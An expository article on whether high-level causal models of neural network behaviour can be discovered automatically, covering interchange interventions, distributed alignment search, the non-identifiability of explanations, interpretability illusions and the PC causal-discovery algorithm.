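# Can high-level causal models of neural network behavior be discovered automatically?

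## How a proposed algorithm is tested against a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic, using numbers set during training. Engineers choose the training procedure, but they do not choose the method the trained network uses to reach its answers, and they usually do not know what it is. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out by studying the insides of networks. In one well-developed line of this work, a researcher guesses an algorithm that the network might run, expresses it as a small causal model, and then changes values inside the network to see whether the output changes as the model predicts. Software already does much of this checking, but people still propose most of the algorithms, and it is an open question whether software could do that too. This matters because researchers can only test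 for algorithms that somebody has thought of.

### Causal models, large and small

The proposed algorithm and the network are both structural causal models. Such a model has a set of variables, some outside inputs that it takes as given, and a function for each variable, called its mechanism, that computes the variable from its parents and the outside inputs. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, write this as a triple (V, U, F), for variables, outside inputs and mechanisms. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to its children. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define Y as a parent of X if changing Y alone changes X when all the other variables are fixed at some setting.

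An intervention replaces the mechanisms of chosen variables and leaves the rest unchanged. A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant, and a soft one gives it a different function. For example, suppose a model with inputs x, y and z computes S1 = x + y and then S2 = S1 + z. On the inputs 1, 3 and 5, it gives S1 = 4 and S2 = 9. Under the hard intervention "set S1 to 9", S1 no longer depends on x and y, which keep their values, and S2 becomes 14.

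A neural network fits the same definition. Its variables are its neurons, its mechanisms are weighted sums followed by simple nonlinear functions, and an intervention overwrites a number partway through the computation. This is the low-level model. Biologists and economists have to infer their causal graphs from data, but anyone who has a network's weights can read its graph off exactly, and can measure and set every variable in it without error. *Causal Abstraction* grants at the outset that the low-level causal facts are already known in this sense, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) also treats the low-level model as perfectly known. The missing piece is a high-level model with perhaps five variables instead of billions.

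One way to cut the graph down is to look for a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph whose parts jointly contribute to a particular behavior. The nodes are components, such as the attention heads that move information between positions in a text, or directions in activation space that represent a concept. The edges are the flows of information between them. For example, in a small language model that should continue the sequence A B C A B with C, one attention head copies each token's identity into the position after it. A second head, the induction head, then finds the position that received the identity of the current token, B, and that position contains C.

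Researchers usually accept a circuit as faithful if removing it degrades the behavior and if the circuit alone still reproduces the behavior when everything outside it is overwritten. Few circuits pass both tests while staying small, and according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behavior. Even a perfect circuit would show only which parts matter, whereas a high-level causal model also has to specify the quantity each part computes.

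### When a small model describes a large one

Causal abstraction is the relation that has to hold between the two levels. It needs two translations. A state map, τ, turns a full set of network activations into values of the high-level variables. An intervention map, ω, turns an intervention on the network into one on the high-level model. Now take any permitted intervention i on the network. A researcher can carry it out, let the network run, and translate the resulting activations upward with τ. Or the researcher can translate the intervention first, carry out ω(i) on the high-level model, and read off the values there. The high-level model H is an abstraction of the low-level model L if both routes end in the same place for every permitted i:

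τ(Solve(L under i)) = Solve(H under ω(i))

"Solve" stands for the values all the variables take once the model has run. Intervening and then abstracting gives the same result as abstracting and then intervening.

Work on neural networks mostly uses a stricter version, constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables and some low-level variables belong to no group. The alignment map is the function that matches each high-level variable to the part of the activations that carries it. Geiger and colleagues prove that three operations are enough to build any such alignment: dropping variables, combining several into one, and merging values that make no relevant difference.

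A small example is a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. Its three hidden neurons compute ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1) and ReLU(x1 + x2), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the output is half their sum. The simplification removes the third neuron and lets the output read x1 and x2 directly. It then combines the other two neurons into one variable and keeps only one bit of it, whether x1 is at least as large as x2. The resulting model checks which number is larger and outputs that number. It describes the network correctly, even though no single neuron does anything so simple.

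### One test, worked through

Testing the condition on a real network requires interventions whose high-level meaning is clear. The standard choice is the interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces some of its activations with the values they take on another input, the source. The following example comes from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), with the numbers used in the Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the method.

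A network receives three numbers and always returns their correct sum. The candidate algorithm is the model above, which adds x and y to get S1 and then adds z. The researcher suspects that a hidden location, L3, carries S1. The candidate returns 9 on the base input [1, 3, 5] and 15 on the source input [4, 5, 6], where S1 = 9. If the researcher replaces S1 in the base run with its value from the source run, the candidate returns 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then makes the same replacement in the network by recording the activations at L3 on the source input and writing them into L3 while the network runs on the base input. An output of 14 counts in favor of the candidate.

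Other outputs are informative too, because each hypothesis about L3 makes its own prediction for this pair.

| What L3 carries | Network's output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 |
| z | 10 |
| y | 11 |
| x | 12 |
| y + z | 12 |
| x + z | 13 |
| x + y | 14 |
| x + y + z | 15 |

Two of the rows predict 12, so this pair cannot distinguish them. Changing the source to [4, 5, 7] does distinguish them, because the prediction for x stays at 12 while the one for y + z rises to 13. Testing therefore requires many pairs.

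Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. Three numbers from 0 to 9 give 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. If the network returned the predicted sum for 930,000 of these pairs, the IIA of the candidate at L3 would be 93%. An IIA of 100% over all pairs means that S1 and L3 play the same causal role on these inputs, and anything lower is approximate abstraction.

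An IIA score has to be compared with a baseline. A location with no influence on the output would still score 6.7% here, because two random pairs of digits have the same sum that often, and when they do, the algorithm predicts that the output won't change. In a task with yes-or-no answers, the baseline is usually about half. When base and source are the same input, IIA only measures whether the two models' outputs agree. IIA is therefore a stricter test than matching behavior, and a network can solve its task without error and still score badly against a particular algorithm.

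### Distributed alignment search

The example took L3 as given. In a real network, the researcher would have to find it among an enormous number of possible locations, because sets of neurons count as well as single ones. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a network of two hidden neurons to illustrate a second difficulty.

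Suppose a network computes the logical "and" of two binary inputs. Its hidden values are the input vector rotated by 20 degrees: h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2 and h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2. It outputs "true" when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1). The candidate algorithm stores the first input in V1 and the second in V2, then combines them. The first test assumes that V1 is stored in h1. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), swapping V1 should change the output to "true". In the network, the swap raises h1 from −0.34 to 0.60 while h2 stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the output remains "false" and the candidate fails. However, rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees gives a first coordinate exactly equal to x1, and swapping that coordinate changes the output to "true", as predicted. The algorithm was therefore right, and the first test failed because it swapped values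 along the wrong axis.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the axes. It works as follows.

1. The researcher fixes the algorithm, picks a place in the network (the output of one layer at one word, say), and decides how many dimensions, k, a high-level variable may occupy there.
2. The algorithm supplies the training labels. For each base and source the researcher performs the swap in the high-level model and records the output. For [1, 3, 5] and [4, 5, 6] the label is 14.
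3. The network runs on both inputs. A rotation matrix expresses the two activation vectors in new coordinates, the source's first k coordinates replace the base's, and the inverse rotation takes the mixed vector back. The network finishes its computation from there.
4. A loss function compares the network's output with the label, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation. The network and the algorithm both stay frozen.
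5. The researcher computes the IIA, preferably on pairs that played no part in the training.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the swap. If the rows of Q are the k learned directions, the new activation is (I − QᵀQ)·r_base + QᵀQ·r_source. This replaces the part of the base activation that lies in the learned subspace with the corresponding part of the source activation and leaves the rest unchanged.

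In the main experiment of the 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal, written (w = x) = (y = z). They compared three high-level models, each of which would solve the task perfectly. The model that computes both equalities reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, where a brute-force search over groups of neurons had reached at most 0.60. A model that computes only the left equality reached 0.99. A model that stores the identity of the first object and leaves the rest to the last step reached at most 0.55, close to chance. These are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs, but the gap is wide enough to rule out the last model as a description of anything DAS could find in that network.

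A second experiment shows that a subspace can score perfectly as a variable and still be mislabeled. The researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. A 256-dimensional subspace scored 1.00 as the variable "the first word entails the second". But a further rotation split that subspace almost cleanly, with an IIA of 0.98, into parts that encode the identities of the two words, so the subspace stored the words themselves rather than the relation between them.

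In plain DAS, researchers choose the subspace size k by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this size together with the rotation, and applied it to the language model Alpaca. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses DAS to trace how language models keep track of pronouns.

Candidate algorithms can also fail badly. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry, the digit that passes from one column to the next in written arithmetic, in two checkpoints of a language model. Boundless DAS searched for a subspace that, when swapped, would exchange the incoming carry and so change exactly one digit of the answer. On held-out problems, the swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for one checkpoint and 12.5% for the other. The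 rates on the tuning problems were similar, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so overfitting does not explain the failure. The model may have no carry variable, may store it somewhere the search did not reach, or may encode it in a form that no rotation isolates. A low IIA is evidence against the combination of algorithm, location and type of encoding, but does not by itself show which part was wrong.

### Where the candidates come from

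DAS needs a proposed algorithm to start, because the algorithm determines the labels. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because researchers first hypothesize what the network computes, then search for where. Huang and colleagues observe that researchers typically propose high-level models from prior knowledge of the task, although some recent work tries to reduce this reliance. Their study reuses models from the literature. One is for the task of deciding whether an item's price lies between two bounds. As most people would, the model checks the price against the lower bound and the upper bound, and requires both checks to pass.

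In the 2021 paper that laid out the method, Geiger and colleagues recommended linguistics and cognitive science as sources of candidate algorithms. In their case study, however, the candidates were simplified versions of the tree-shaped logical algorithm that had generated the correct labels for the training data, a collection of logically intricate sentence pairs. A BERT-based network that got 88% of the test pairs right partly realized the tree structure, while a simpler network that got 46% right showed no sign of it. The test depended on knowing a correct algorithm for the task before the first experiment, and most tasks of interest have no known correct algorithm.

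Saulus and colleagues point out that people can propose an algorithm for two-digit addition because they have mastered addition, but nobody has a list of candidate algorithms for a network that predicts how proteins fold. Other papers from this year describe a similar dependence on human input. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) contrasts its approach with causal abstraction analysis, in which the researcher supplies the high-level model or the alignment hypothesis. *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (November 2026) describes learning abstract variables from low-level information as a key open challenge, and notes that earlier methods need every abstract variable to be given in advance, either directly or through data.

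To discover a high-level model instead of proposing one, a method would have to settle three things:

- Which variables there are. In the addition example, is there an intermediate x + y, an intermediate y + z, or none at all? The grain of the values belongs here too. The model of the larger-number network keeps one bit where the neurons hold real numbers.
- How the variables depend on one another. S2 depends on S1 and z, and S1 does not depend on z. The network's own graph settles this only in part, since neurons with dense connections can realize a high-level model with very few arrows.
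- Where each variable sits in the network, which is the alignment map.

DAS finds only the last of these, and only when a person supplies the other two. Automatic circuit discovery finds components and the connections between them, but a person still has to interpret them. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, provide possible variables but no algorithm to connect them. The three unknowns are also hard to find separately because a wrong variable produces the same low score as a wrong location, as the missing carry shows.

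### What the evidence can settle

A high-level model is identifiable if any two equally careful programs, given the same evidence, would have to return the same one. More precisely, a quantity is identifiable if the available evidence, under stated assumptions, determines it up to an equivalence class, which is a set of models that cannot be told apart using that evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability research should state its claims in these terms, naming the quantity, the interventions that bear on it and the equivalence class.

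An observer who sees only the addition network's inputs and outputs cannot tell whether it adds x and y first or y and z first, because both algorithms always return the right sum. Relative to that evidence, the two algorithms belong to one equivalence class. An observer who can also swap activations at L3 can distinguish them, because on the pair above one predicts 14 and the other 12. More evidence makes the class smaller but seldom reduces it to a single algorithm, and several quite different algorithms can each reach a high IIA on the same network.

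When a test leaves a class of candidate algorithms that it can't tell apart, how much this matters depends on how the candidates differ. Many theorems about recovering hidden variables guarantee an answer only up to permutation and rescaling, so the order and units of the variables remain undetermined, which is harmless for most purposes. A class that contained both orders of addition would be a nuisance. If it contained both a safe algorithm and an unsafe one, the result would be useless to an auditor.

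Different kinds of causal questions also need different evidence. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts these questions into three levels, and in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) he states that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues describe the levels as seeing, doing and imagining. Joshi and colleagues illustrate them with a language model that refuses harmful requests.

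Association tells us which things occur together. For example, a researcher might train a probe, a simple classifier, on a layer's activations and find that it predicts refusal. This shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer helps produce it. Geiger and colleagues (2021) construct a network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role.

In an intervention, the researcher overwrites the layer's activations and compares the refusal rate over a set of prompts before and after the change. A difference shows that changing the layer's activations affects refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new kinds of attack.

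Counterfactual questions concern a single case that has already happened. For example, if a prompt got past a model's refusal, we can ask which change in the activations would have made the model refuse. The answer holds for that one run, and extending it to other prompts requires a structural model.

Most sciences cannot check counterfactuals directly, because nobody can observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. A network can process the same prompt again with one activation changed, so counterfactuals about activations can be checked directly. An interchange intervention on a single pair of inputs is one such check. But Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactuals in general largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Part of the difficulty is that a question like "Would the model have refused if it had represented the request as harmful?" does not correspond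 to any particular change in the activations until somebody has a variable for perceived harm and an alignment map that locates it.

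## Why many different algorithms pass the same test

A program could automate the guess by generating many candidate algorithms, fitting an alignment map for each, and keeping the one with the highest IIA. This works only if a single algorithm, or a family of similar ones, has the highest score. In networks small enough to check exhaustively, several algorithms usually tie for the top score. If the alignment map is flexible enough, all the candidates tie.

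### Every explanation of one tiny network

The XOR function returns 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then listed the explanations that pass the usual tests. They searched in both orders that researchers use.

The first search started from circuits. The researchers ran every possible circuit as if it were a complete network and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to read every neuron in each of these circuits as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. The second search started from algorithms. The researchers took only two candidate formulas for XOR, tried to place their intermediate steps in every possible group of neurons,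 and kept the placements with an IIA of 1.00. After they discarded placements contained in a larger one, 159 remained, with at least one for each formula.

These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement, as a second XOR network in the paper's appendix shows. One of its circuits has 24 valid readings. One neuron computes NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) in half of them and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0) in the other half. The neuron's activation falls as more of the inputs are 1, so a cutoff near zero makes it a NAND gate and a cutoff near 0.32 makes it a NOR gate. It is probably most natural to say that the neuron counts the ones, but the search allowed only two-valued variables.

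The algorithm-first results for that network are also less alarming than they look. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four reached perfect IIA. Two of these, "not both, and at least one" and "neither both nor none", use the same neurons for the same purpose and differ only in which value they label 1. The other two are the same pair with a redundant final step added. It is still uncertain whether the network performs the redundant step, and which of two interchangeable neurons carries "at least one".

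Interventions therefore reduce the number of possible explanations. Across the networks with three neurons per layer, an average of 2.7 algorithms and about 10 placements passed the IIA test, compared with 107,000 readings from the circuit-first search. But as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds, because the search had to skip the densest circuits.

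A network trained on a single trivial task has a lot of spare capacity, so one trained on more tasks might leave less room for alternative explanations. To test this, the researchers trained networks on up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly between one task and four, but did not change significantly after that. A language model performs vastly more tasks but also has vastly more neurons, and the experiment does not show which effect is stronger at that scale.

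Better training did not solve the problem either. Training to a much lower error reduced the number of algorithms only modestly. Adding noise to the inputs nearly halved the average number of circuits, from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000.

Exhaustive search is impossible in larger networks, so the researchers looked for a counterexample. They trained a network on images of handwritten zeros and ones from the MNIST dataset, with 128 neurons in each early layer and three in each late layer. The late layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if its early layers contain any valid circuit. This shows that realistic data does not eliminate the problem, although the part of the network they searched was as small as before.

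Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation is enough. It would mean rejecting a completely different account of the network just because it has one more node, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation.

### With an unrestricted map, any algorithm fits

The XOR search assigned variables to whole neurons. Distributed alignment search also allows rotations, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the researcher to stop there. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, with a perfect score on every interchange intervention. The theorem has five assumptions:

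1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another. This holds for text and for digital images.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. At every layer, and for every possible output, some setting of the activations makes the network produce that output.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
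5. The network gives the correct answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, almost surely satisfy the second assumption before training. The third assumption can fail in theory, because some language models cannot produce every word in their vocabulary, but such failures seem to be rare in practice.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time, and the map re-expresses each layer's activations in new coordinates. Since the inputs are countable and the real numbers are uncountable, the map can assign every state the layer reaches its own number in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole state, and with it the value of any variable the algorithm might contain.

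Swapping one coordinate between two runs produces a mixture of serial numbers that does not occur when that layer is left alone. The map has to translate this mixture back into activations, and nothing so far determines which ones. In the proof, the map sends the mixture to activations that make the network produce the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

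The addition example shows that the resulting score means little. On the pair of inputs tested, the algorithm that first adds x and y predicts 14 after the swap, and the one that first adds y and z predicts 12. One map translates the mixture into activations that yield 14, and another into activations that yield 12. Both algorithms reach an IIA of 100% on the same network because each map contains the answers its algorithm requires.

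Sutter and colleagues also tested whether gradient descent can find such a map, since the proof shows only that one exists. They returned to the task of judging whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, and used invertible neural networks as alignment maps. With linear maps, the IIA of the best algorithms dropped sharply in the third layer, which looks like evidence about where the network stores its variables. With the more flexible neural-network maps, their IIA was close to perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even on untrained networks with random weights. However, the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. By the theorem, a perfect map exists for this algorithm too, and the researchers attribute the failure to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

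They repeated the test on Pythia, a suite of language models available at many sizes and stages of training. The task was indirect object identification: after "Ana and Ben left the shop, and Ben handed the keys to", the model should continue with "Ana". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the algorithm aligned with models of all sizes, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were still random. The 410-million-parameter model began to perform the task at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map had a near-perfect IIA from step 0.

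### Restricting the map and changing the inputs

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, which cannot store a table of answers. In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy and approached 100% only after full training, as a measure of what the model has learned should. But Sutter and colleagues found cases in which a linear map scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task by itself. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant variables linearly.

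Researchers disagree about whether there is a good reason to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear form, but reports that, as of August 2025, there was no known example of a nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. The lack of examples supports the restriction less strongly than it seems, because researchers who search with linear maps will mostly find linear variables. If they use flexible maps instead, a high score is only weak evidence that the network implements the algorithm being tested.

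A second remedy is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on different names, its IIA was low. This suggests that the map had learned facts about particular names rather than a general variable for their order. The choice of new inputs matters, because the same kind of map did well on unseen sentences with familiar names. A discovery program that holds out a random tenth of its data would therefore miss the problem.

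### Dormant pathways

Linear maps can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that swapping part of an activation can produce the predicted output by a route the network does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is zero times the first unit plus twice the second plus the third. Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, though changing it would change the output.

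Suppose x is 3 in the base run and 7 in the source run. Swapping the third unit changes the output from 3 to 7, as expected. If we instead swap along the diagonal between the first two units, the activations differ by 4 in the first unit and by 0 in the second, and the swap splits this difference equally, adding 2 to each. The hidden values become (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. The diagonal passes the test perfectly, although neither unit carries anything from input to output when the network runs normally.

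Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model that performs indirect object identification. Previous work had traced how this model passes along the position of the repeated name and found no significant role for the MLP (a block of neurons) in layer 8. They used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then measured how much a swap along each direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A 100% reduction means the preference is gone, and anything higher means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

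| What was swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping the whole MLP slightly helped the model give the correct answer, but swapping one direction in it removed almost half of the model's preference for that answer. Most of this effect vanished when the researchers took out the part of the direction that doesn't influence later layers. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on later layers.

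Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad. They showed that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, so a researcher who applied it strictly would reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They also attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

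In the copying network, whether a direction counts as "illusory" depends on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that rotating the hidden layer makes the diagonal the working direction and turns the other two into a disconnected and a dormant one. They reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a network's division into components means anything for its algorithm. Makelov and colleagues also have an argument that does not rely on this. Their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains a direction like the one they found, and they consider it implausible that all of these MLPs represent the variable.

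If swapping a learned direction has a larger effect than swapping the whole component, that is a warning sign, since a part should not do more than the whole. But it does not separate spurious directions from genuine ones. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the direction Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also has an excess effect, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole component. Checking for unusually large activations does not help either, because a learned swap can open a dormant pathway with a change no larger than the ordinary difference between two inputs.

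Méloux and colleagues suggest that the two sides want different things from an explanation, which seems right. Someone who wants to control a model can use any direction that reliably changes its output, but explaining how the model reached a particular answer requires finding the pathway that was active when it produced that answer.

### A carry variable that the network does not use

The dormant-pathway illusion requires a direction that affects nothing, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that two directions in normal use can produce a similar error. Suppose one direction separates the inputs into two groups, another steers the output, and the network never uses the first to control the second. An alignment map can create what they call a parasite feature by tying the two directions together, so that swapping the value on the first pushes the activations along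 the second.

To show this, they invented a grammar rule that no competent model should follow, under which masculine subjects take a singular verb and feminine subjects a plural one, as in "the woman next to the counter are". They then searched a one-billion-parameter Pythia model for a variable that would make the verb's number depend on the subject's gender, and found one with a strong effect on held-out sentences. Their map was only slightly more flexible than the rotations of ordinary DAS, in that it could also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates.

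The second case concerns the carry in two-digit addition, a much more plausible variable. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. Rotations fail to find a carry variable in it, but the slightly more flexible map finds one. For example, 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 does not. Replacing the supposed carry in the first problem with the one from the second changes the model's answer from 91 to 81, as the school algorithm predicts.

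The researchers then moved the activations to many points in the two-dimensional space that the map had found and recorded how the answers changed. Problems with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while the answer rose or fell by ten along the other. The problems all lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. By contrast, in the genuine case of subject-verb agreement, the inputs lay in the regions that produce their own outputs. Removing the supposed carry space lowered the model's accuracy only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random spaces of the same size left it at 99.1%. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this alone would not prove that the space is unused. But the researchers could also use the same carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, which no sensible addition algorithm would do.

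Sutter and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever the first direction separates the groups clearly enough relative to how far the activations have to move along the second. The theorem covers all invertible linear maps, and a version with stricter conditions covers rotations. In the experiments, however, rotations were much less able to produce parasites, which is a reason to prefer them even if they miss some real variables. This also matters for failures like the carry searches in the previous section. A researcher who responds to a low score by making the map more flexible may find a variable that isn't there, and good results on held-out examples will not reveal the mistake.

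### Accepting several explanations

Perhaps researchers should not require a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses a pragmatic position on which an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behavior and lets people control it. Several explanations can then coexist, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions. Two algorithms with a perfect IIA, however, agree only on the inputs and interventions that somebody tried, so the pragmatic position works well for an engineer who stays within that range.

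Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, take a different approach and compare explanations without stating them. On their definition, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all such networks, so they approximate the comparison:

1. They find the components that do not contribute to the behavior in each of two networks, and alter them to obtain variants that should still run the same algorithm.
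2. They measure how well a linear function can convert the internal activations of one network into those of another.
3. They check whether a network's variants resemble it more closely than they resemble the other network. If the variants are closer to their own original only about half the time, the method treats the two networks as running the same algorithm and gives a score near 1. If they are always closer, the score is 0.

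The first test used networks whose algorithms were already known. Six programs checked whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, four by sorting and two by counting, and each program was used to produce 100 networks. Networks with the same program scored high when compared with one another. Networks with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and those with a sorting program averaged 0.01 against those with a counting program. The score therefore reflects how similar two algorithms are as well as whether they are the same. On indirect object identification, models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two, which matches earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

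This could save a lot of work, because if a 160-million-parameter model runs the same algorithm as one with 2.8 billion, researchers need to interpret only the smaller one. But the method does not identify the algorithm, and it requires knowing which components are irrelevant before producing the variants. It also depends on restricting the alignment maps. Sun and Toneva note that if all maps are allowed, every circuit with the right behavior can count as an implementation of every interpretation, and equivalence becomes trivial.

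### What a search has to assume

Automation makes these problems worse because it removes the plausibility check that people make without noticing. Sutter and colleagues call their gender rule benign because no researcher would propose that a language model follows it. A program that generates candidates freely might well propose it, find that it scores perfectly and report a discovery. The program will make more false discoveries as it tries more candidates and uses more flexible maps. Restricting it to algorithms that people find plausible would restore the check, but would also rule out the unfamiliar algorithms that make automation worthwhile.

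A discovery method therefore has to add assumptions that shrink the equivalence class. Some concern the alignment map, such as requiring it to be a rotation. Others concern where variables sit in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that a constructive abstraction shows where a variable sits, whereas exact agreement under interventions does not, because it survives any reversible re-encoding of the network's state. Still others concern the variables themselves. A method might assume that they are statistically independent, that they vary in different ways across datasets, or that each has an anchor, a low-level variable linked to it and to no other high-level variable.

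If the network does not meet these assumptions, the method may still return a single answer. This is more misleading than a long list of candidates because nothing in the output reveals the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues warn that the constraints needed for identifiability may be unrealistic. But with full access to the network, researchers can test at least some of the assumptions directly.

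## Constraint-based causal discovery on activations

Causal discovery is the field of statistics that infers causal graphs from data, so its algorithms are natural candidates to replace the human guess. They take a table with one column per variable and one row per observation. For a neural network, the columns would be activations at chosen locations and the rows would be inputs. The algorithms could supply the arrows of a high-level model, but somebody would have to choose its variables beforehand. Even for the arrows, the standard methods rely on assumptions that networks violate.

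### The PC algorithm on four variables

Constraint-based methods test which variables are statistically independent and look for graphs that would produce exactly those independences. The best known is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It relies on conditional independence. Two variables are independent given a third if, once we know the third, knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

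Take the addition network again and record four quantities: the inputs x and y, the sum S1 = x + y, and the output S2 = S1 + z. The inputs vary independently, and nobody records z, so it acts as random noise on S2. Suppose for now that a little random noise enters S1 as well. The true graph has three arrows: x → S1, y → S1 and S1 → S2. Following the steps that Yu, Li and Liu (2016) set out in *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, PC finds it like this:

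1. It connects every pair of variables, which gives six edges.
2. It tests each pair without conditioning on anything. Since x and y are independent, it deletes the edge between them.
3. It tests the remaining pairs given one neighboring variable. Once S1 is known, neither x nor y helps to predict S2, so PC deletes x–S2 and y–S2 and notes that S1 separated them.
4. It tests given two neighbors. Even when x and y are known, S1 still helps to predict S2, because the noise in S1 carries through to the output. The edge stays, and three edges remain.
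5. It looks for colliders, variables with arrows coming in from two others that are not connected to each other. Both x and y have an edge to S1, and PC separated them without conditioning on S1. If S1 were their common cause or lay on a path from one to the other, they would have been dependent in step 2. The arrows must therefore be x → S1 ← y.
6. It propagates these directions. An arrow from S2 to S1 would create another collider, x → S1 ← S2, but PC needed S1 to separate x from S2, which rules a collider out. The last arrow is therefore S1 → S2.

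The independences determine every arrow here, but often they don't. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) explain in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* that the chain X → Y → Z, its reverse, and the fork X ← Y → Z all imply only that X and Z are independent given Y. PC therefore returns X – Y – Z without arrowheads. Its output represents an equivalence class of graphs with the same edges and the same colliders, drawn as one graph with arrowheads only where all members of the class agree.

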